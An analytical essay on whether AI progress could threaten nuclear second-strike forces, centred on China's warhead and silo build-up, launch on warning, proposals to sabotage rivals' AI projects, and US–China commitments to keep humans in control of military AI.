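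Perry World House argues that the speed of AI matters less than how quickly armed forces can absorb it. Working new tools into training, doctrine and daily routine takes years. This is a good reason to doubt that a disarming strike could become possible within months, because such a strike would need many units to act together. It is less reassuring about a small intelligence team that analyses satellite images, which could adopt better software without retraining an army.

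### Quick responses are often the dangerous ones

The table gives rough judgements of how quickly a nuclear power could adopt each response.

| Response | Time needed | Main new danger |
|---|---|---|
| Let more officers order a launch | Days | A mistaken or unauthorised launch |
| Disperse launchers and submarines | Days or weeks | The rival takes it for preparation to attack |
| Launch on warning | Years, or days if the sensors already exist | A launch after a false alarm |
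| Sabotage the rival's AI | Months or years to gain access | Retaliation, and possibly war |
| Build more missiles, silos and submarines | Years | An arms race |

A government that expected a rival's advantage to become usable in ten years could build submarines, but one that expected it in six months would have to choose from the quicker responses. So even if fast AI progress never made a disarming strike possible, it could push states towards riskier ways of protecting themselves.

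A state's wealth also affects how it responds. China can afford new silos, satellites and submarines at the same time, but North Korea cannot. Giving a general the authority to launch costs almost nothing, so a poor state might do that first.

### China's new warheads and silos

China has responded on a large scale by expanding its arsenal, which is slow and expensive. According to *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026), which draws on Chinese-language sources, China had about 290 warheads in 2019, most of them on missiles that could not reach the continental United States. It now has about 620. An attack that destroyed 95 per cent of them would leave about 31, compared with about 15 in 2019.

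Building more warheads helps less if the attacker also improves. With 1,000 warheads, China would have 50 left if the attacker destroyed 95 per cent of them, but only 20 if it destroyed 98 per cent. That is fewer than the 31 China would have left today if an attacker destroyed 95 per cent of its 620 warheads.

The silos may add more protection than the warheads. If China has loaded 100 of its 320 new silos and an attacker can't tell which, aiming two warheads at each silo would use 640 warheads to destroy 100 missiles, or 6.4 per missile instead of 2. The 640 warheads would be more than a third of those the United States has deployed. Kristensen and colleagues add that the silo fields are beyond the range of American conventional cruise missiles, so an attacker might have to use nuclear weapons.

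The same silos could frighten American planners. If China ever put a three-warhead missile in each one, they would hold 960 warheads, enough to aim two at each of the 400 American silos with 160 left over. Nothing suggests that China has done this, but the United States has to plan years ahead and can't see into the silos either.

The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Kristensen and colleagues think the Pentagon reached this figure by assuming that the stockpile would keep growing as it did from 2019 to 2023. The same growth would bring the stockpile to 1,500 by 2035, which the Pentagon projected in 2022 but has left out of its reports since. In 1984, the US Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, an estimate that proved far too high.

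Growth has also slowed. El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* (2026) cites a SIPRI estimate that China added about 20 warheads in 2025. To reach 1,000 by the end of 2030, it would have to add about 76 a year, nearly four times as many. Kristensen and colleagues think China's existing plutonium and highly enriched uranium could be enough for about 1,000 warheads, and that a much larger arsenal would require producing more. Zhang considers nuclear material a weaker constraint than many analysts assume.

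Equipment meant to protect a deterrent may not work. According to press reports in early 2024, American intelligence had found that corruption left some Chinese silos with lids that would not open properly for a launch. Satellite images that spring showed covers over more than 30 silos at one field, which Kristensen and colleagues connect with repairs. China may therefore have lacked, for a time, protection it had paid for.

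### Why China is building

Zhang argues that China is building up its nuclear forces mainly because it fears its missiles would not survive American counterforce and missile defences. In his account, China has always sized its nuclear forces to its main adversary. In the 1980s this was the Soviet Union. Chinese leaders thought they had enough once they could hit Soviet cities in reply, so they stopped building warheads and making nuclear material, although China could hardly have retaliated against the United States. After 2011 they came to see the United States as the main adversary, and they settled the size of the new force during the military reforms of 2015 and 2016.

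These dates suggest that AI did not start the build-up, because Chinese leaders decided on it before today's AI systems existed, though AI may now be a reason to continue. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a New York Times review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies found military researchers worried that AI would help American forces find, track and strike Chinese missiles faster. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the newspaper that Beijing thinks AI makes it much harder for its missiles to survive.

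The studies are good evidence of what Chinese researchers fear but weaker evidence of what Xi Jinping believes. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) notes that the review contains no official Chinese statement and does not show that AI can already find the missiles. Researchers who want money for new missiles also have a reason to stress the threat.

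Technical fears alone cannot explain the timing. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) notes that Chinese experts had worried about American missile defences and precision weapons for decades, while the country's leaders seemed to have other priorities. It attributes the change to a new calculation by the leaders, as China's rise brought growing disputes with Western countries. Zhang's account fits well with this explanation, that a hostile relationship gave China a reason to spend money on an old technical worry.

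Some American officials and analysts think China wants more than a nuclear force that can survive an attack. Some believe it seeks parity with the United States, others that it wants to coerce its neighbours or is preparing for a limited nuclear war. Parity is the weakest of these explanations, since even 1,500 warheads would be less than half the American stockpile. Coercion is harder to dismiss, because if China were sure it could retaliate, it would have less to fear from American nuclear threats and might put more pressure on Taiwan. A force built to survive an attack could therefore also help China coerce others. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) thinks the build-up and China's interest in launching while under attack raise doubts about whether it still wants only stability with the United States.

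Chinese officials deny that anything has changed. A white paper of November 2025 repeated that China would never use nuclear weapons first and would keep its forces at the minimum level its security requires. But Kristensen and colleagues point out that China has never said how many weapons that is, so the promise sets no limit on the size of its arsenal.

Zhang predicts that the size of China's build-up will depend heavily on which missile defences and counterforce weapons the United States builds. If Congress kept cutting Golden Dome and China sped up anyway, that would be evidence against his prediction, although a decision to dig silos can take years to show its effect.

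A larger force may also reduce Chinese leaders' fear of losing their missiles, which Kristensen and colleagues suggest would make them less likely to overreact in a crisis. If so, some of China's build-up could improve crisis stability while it worsens arms-race stability.

### Launch on warning in China

By early 2025 China probably had five early-warning satellites, according to the Pentagon, and its missile forces were practising launch on warning, which Chinese texts call an "early warning counterstrike".

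Kristensen and colleagues describe a Chinese exercise in November 2021 in which umpires told a missile unit that an enemy strike would kill it in five minutes. The normal drill was to drive away, but the commander ordered his crews to fire from where they stood. It is unclear from the account whether the unit had nuclear or conventional missiles. The United States and Russia have kept similar options for decades and insist that these options are stabilising, so Kristensen and colleagues find it reasonable to expect China to want the same.

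Incoming missiles would take 30 minutes to arrive and the alert up to four, leaving Chinese leaders at most 26 minutes to check the warning, decide, and launch their own missiles from their silos.

Suppose a country's warning system produces one serious false alarm every five years, and its leaders have a 1 in 200 chance of launching by mistake each time. The risk of a mistaken launch is then 0.1 per cent a year, or about 3 per cent over 30 years. If three countries each ran this risk, the chance of at least one mistaken launch in 30 years would be about 9 per cent. China would accept this risk mainly to protect its silos, since its tunnels and submarines already make it hard to disarm.

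AI could reduce the number of false alarms, but it could also make leaders feel they have less time to check them. Two researchers at China's Academy of Military Science estimate that AI could cut the time the United States needs for a nuclear decision from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. Quicker decisions would not make American missiles fly faster or help them find launchers, but Chinese officers who believed the estimate might expect less warning from American preparations and keep their own forces readier to fire.

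Chinese military researchers also see danger in their own systems. Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine* reports that two military institutes warned in 2026 that AI could amplify false information and disrupt decisions throughout the chain of command. A launch-on-warning force would have only minutes to find such an error.

### Who may launch, and who holds the warheads

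Giving commanders advance authority to retaliate guards against the loss of the leadership, but every additional officer who can launch adds to the risk of a mistake. If 20 commanders each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of launching wrongly on each day of a crisis, the chance that at least one would do so within 30 days would be about 6 per cent.

China's leaders, by contrast, keep control through the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the armed forces. At the fourth of six alert stages described by Kristensen and colleagues, designated base commanders gain the authority to launch, but only once a formal order arrives from the commission. A successful attack on China's leadership might therefore delay retaliation, though it wouldn't destroy the missiles.

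Xi has removed many senior officers, including leaders of the missile forces. Kristensen and colleagues think this makes him unlikely to hand warheads to the military in normal times. Storing the warheads centrally reduces the danger of an unauthorised launch but means an attacker has to hit fewer places. Putting armed missiles on trucks and submarines would do the reverse, so Xi has to weigh his fear of an American strike against his distrust of his own officers.

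Dispersal at sea raises the same problem, because a submarine's warheads are useful only if they are aboard when it patrols. On 6 July 2026 China fired a submarine missile more than 7,200 kilometres into the Pacific. Kristensen and colleagues believe it was an older type that cannot reach the continental United States from waters near China. The Pentagon, however, thinks China has already replaced that type on patrol with a longer-range missile.

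### Sabotaging a rival's AI

A threatened state could also try to stop a rival from gaining the advantage. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, proposed a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start with spying and covert interference, move on to open cyber attacks, and finally bomb data centres. Because each state would expect this, none would make the bid.

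Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the leading powers are already in this situation, because data centres are large and hard to defend. To keep it stable, they want states to make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and open some projects to inspection.

Delaying a rival's AI would appeal to a state worried about its missiles. A one-year delay would give the state more time to build submarines or train its crews, which might shorten or close the window of vulnerability. It would also be cheaper than matching a new missile defence.

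Critics object that nobody can observe AI progress the way satellites observe missile silos. Suppose that 5 out of every 100 large AI projects are dangerous bids for dominance. If a spy agency detects 80 per cent of those and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the ordinary ones, it will flag 4 dangerous projects and 9 or 10 ordinary ones. If its government attacked every flagged project, about seven in ten attacks would hit ordinary ones.

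Sabotage also delays a project without ending it. Engineers can copy the software, repair the machines and move the work to hidden or better protected sites, and they will probably fix the security flaw the saboteur used. Nuclear deterrence depends on a punishment that no gain could justify, but a state might accept losing a data centre to gain a decisive lead in AI. A state that feared sabotage might also work faster and hide more, which would make its rival more nervous.

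The threat may not be believable at its most violent stage either. Bombing a data centre in the United States or China would be an act of war against a nuclear power. A state would do it only if it feared the rival's AI more than nuclear retaliation, and a state that could not rely on its own second strike would be poorly placed to take that risk.

Sabotage would often come too late to protect a state's nuclear forces. Destroying the centre where a rival trained its search software would not affect satellites already in orbit or copies of the software already in use. The rival could probably run those copies on far fewer computers than it needed for training, in a building that nobody would recognise as a target.

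### Promises to keep humans in control

Rivals might reduce some of these pressures by agreement, although the conditions for reaching one are poor. New START has expired, and China rejects three-way talks on cutting nuclear weapons because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. The New York Times review suggests that fear of American AI could make China even less willing to accept limits.

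Perry World House nevertheless thinks that agreements on AI and nuclear weapons may be easier to reach than others. Much of the technology comes from private companies, so some of the standards and tests for it are public. Governments could refer to these in an agreement without revealing secret programmes.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that a human should always make the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Clubic, which cites the New York Times, no official talks about AI's role in that decision followed. The agreement addresses a real danger because it would rule out a system that launched without human approval, but it does almost nothing to reduce the fear of a disarming strike. A president could order an attack on 130 launchers located by AI without breaking the agreement. By Horowitz's reasoning, the states that most doubt their ability to retaliate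 after a first strike are also the least likely to make such a promise.

The Arms Control Association calls the principle necessary but insufficient, because states have no agreed definitions and no means of holding each other to it. It proposes technical talks on "firebreaks", automatic blocks in command systems that would stop AI from taking steps towards nuclear escalation. For example, software that ranks targets in a conventional war could leave an early-warning radar off its list until a senior officer had reviewed it. Firebreaks could reduce the dangers of entanglement, but a state planning a disarming strike would switch them off.

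### The US–China AI dialogue

After Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, as Berkowitz (2026) also reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

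Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, described its purpose in a speech shortly before that month's summit in Shenzhen. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he also warned against illusions about how far the two countries differ on AI.

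After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved" in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This commitment is broader than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear use. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included it. The Chinese news agency Xinhua quoted Xi more generally as wanting AI to remain under human control.

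On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, and that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply.

None of this limits what either side may build to find or intercept the other's missiles. The dialogue's published aims concern the safety of AI models, not the survival of missiles. It could still help if officials discussed nuclear forces there, for example by explaining what kinds of data their search software uses.

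A channel for reporting incidents may be the most practical measure rivals could agree on. If a faulty American underwater drone strayed into a Chinese submarine's patrol area, the United States could report the fault before Chinese officers drew their own conclusions. The message would be more credible if the United States also withdrew the drone and if its earlier reports had proved true.

Rivals could draw on older agreements, such as the rules the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on in 1972 for how their ships and aircraft should behave when they met at sea. Similar rules could require states to mark uncrewed vehicles, keep them a set distance from certain ports, and give notice of tests. China has done some of this without a treaty. In September 2024 it warned the United States and France before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific, though it did not warn Japan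 or the Philippines. Such rules make accidents less frightening, but they do not reduce either side's ability to attack nuclear forces.

### Agreements that would protect the missiles

An agreement not to track missile submarines would directly address the fear that they are vulnerable. Two navies could promise to keep their attack submarines and drones out of named areas where the other's missile submarines patrol. Trying to verify this across the open ocean would reveal where the missile submarines were. Verification would be easier in a defended area close to home, where the submarines' owner already searches for intruders and could produce a captured drone as proof that its rival had broken the promise.

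The United States would give up more than China in such a deal. Chinese forces can hardly find American submarines anyway, while the US Navy would lose the chance to follow Chinese submarines from port and would have to keep away from waters where it might need to fight in a war over Taiwan. China would have to offer something in return, such as a promise not to attack early-warning satellites. The United States might also want China to have a more secure second-strike force, because Chinese leaders would then have less reason to launch on warning.

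Limits on interceptors would also address what Zhang sees as the main cause of China's build-up. A ceiling on interceptors in orbit would be fairly easy to verify, because other countries can track satellites. But the United States is moving away from such limits, and a ceiling low enough to reassure China might leave too few interceptors to stop a North Korean attack.

The Arms Control Association also wants the major powers to move away from postures that call for prompt nuclear retaliation. That change would reduce the danger of a launch after a false alarm. But a government will not give up launch on warning while it thinks silo missiles are most of its nuclear force. It would first need to trust that its submarines and mobile launchers could survive an attack.

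Governments could also be more careful about what they claim in public, since even a false claim that they can find launchers can frighten a rival. This restraint requires no spending or treaty, but it would not help if they really could find the launchers.

Kristensen and colleagues warn that official estimates of Chinese forces rarely come with evidence and can reflect worst-case thinking. A projection that China will have 1,500 warheads can persuade Congress to pay for more interceptors or to put stored warheads back on American missiles. Chinese planners would then have new evidence that the United States wanted to be able to disarm them.
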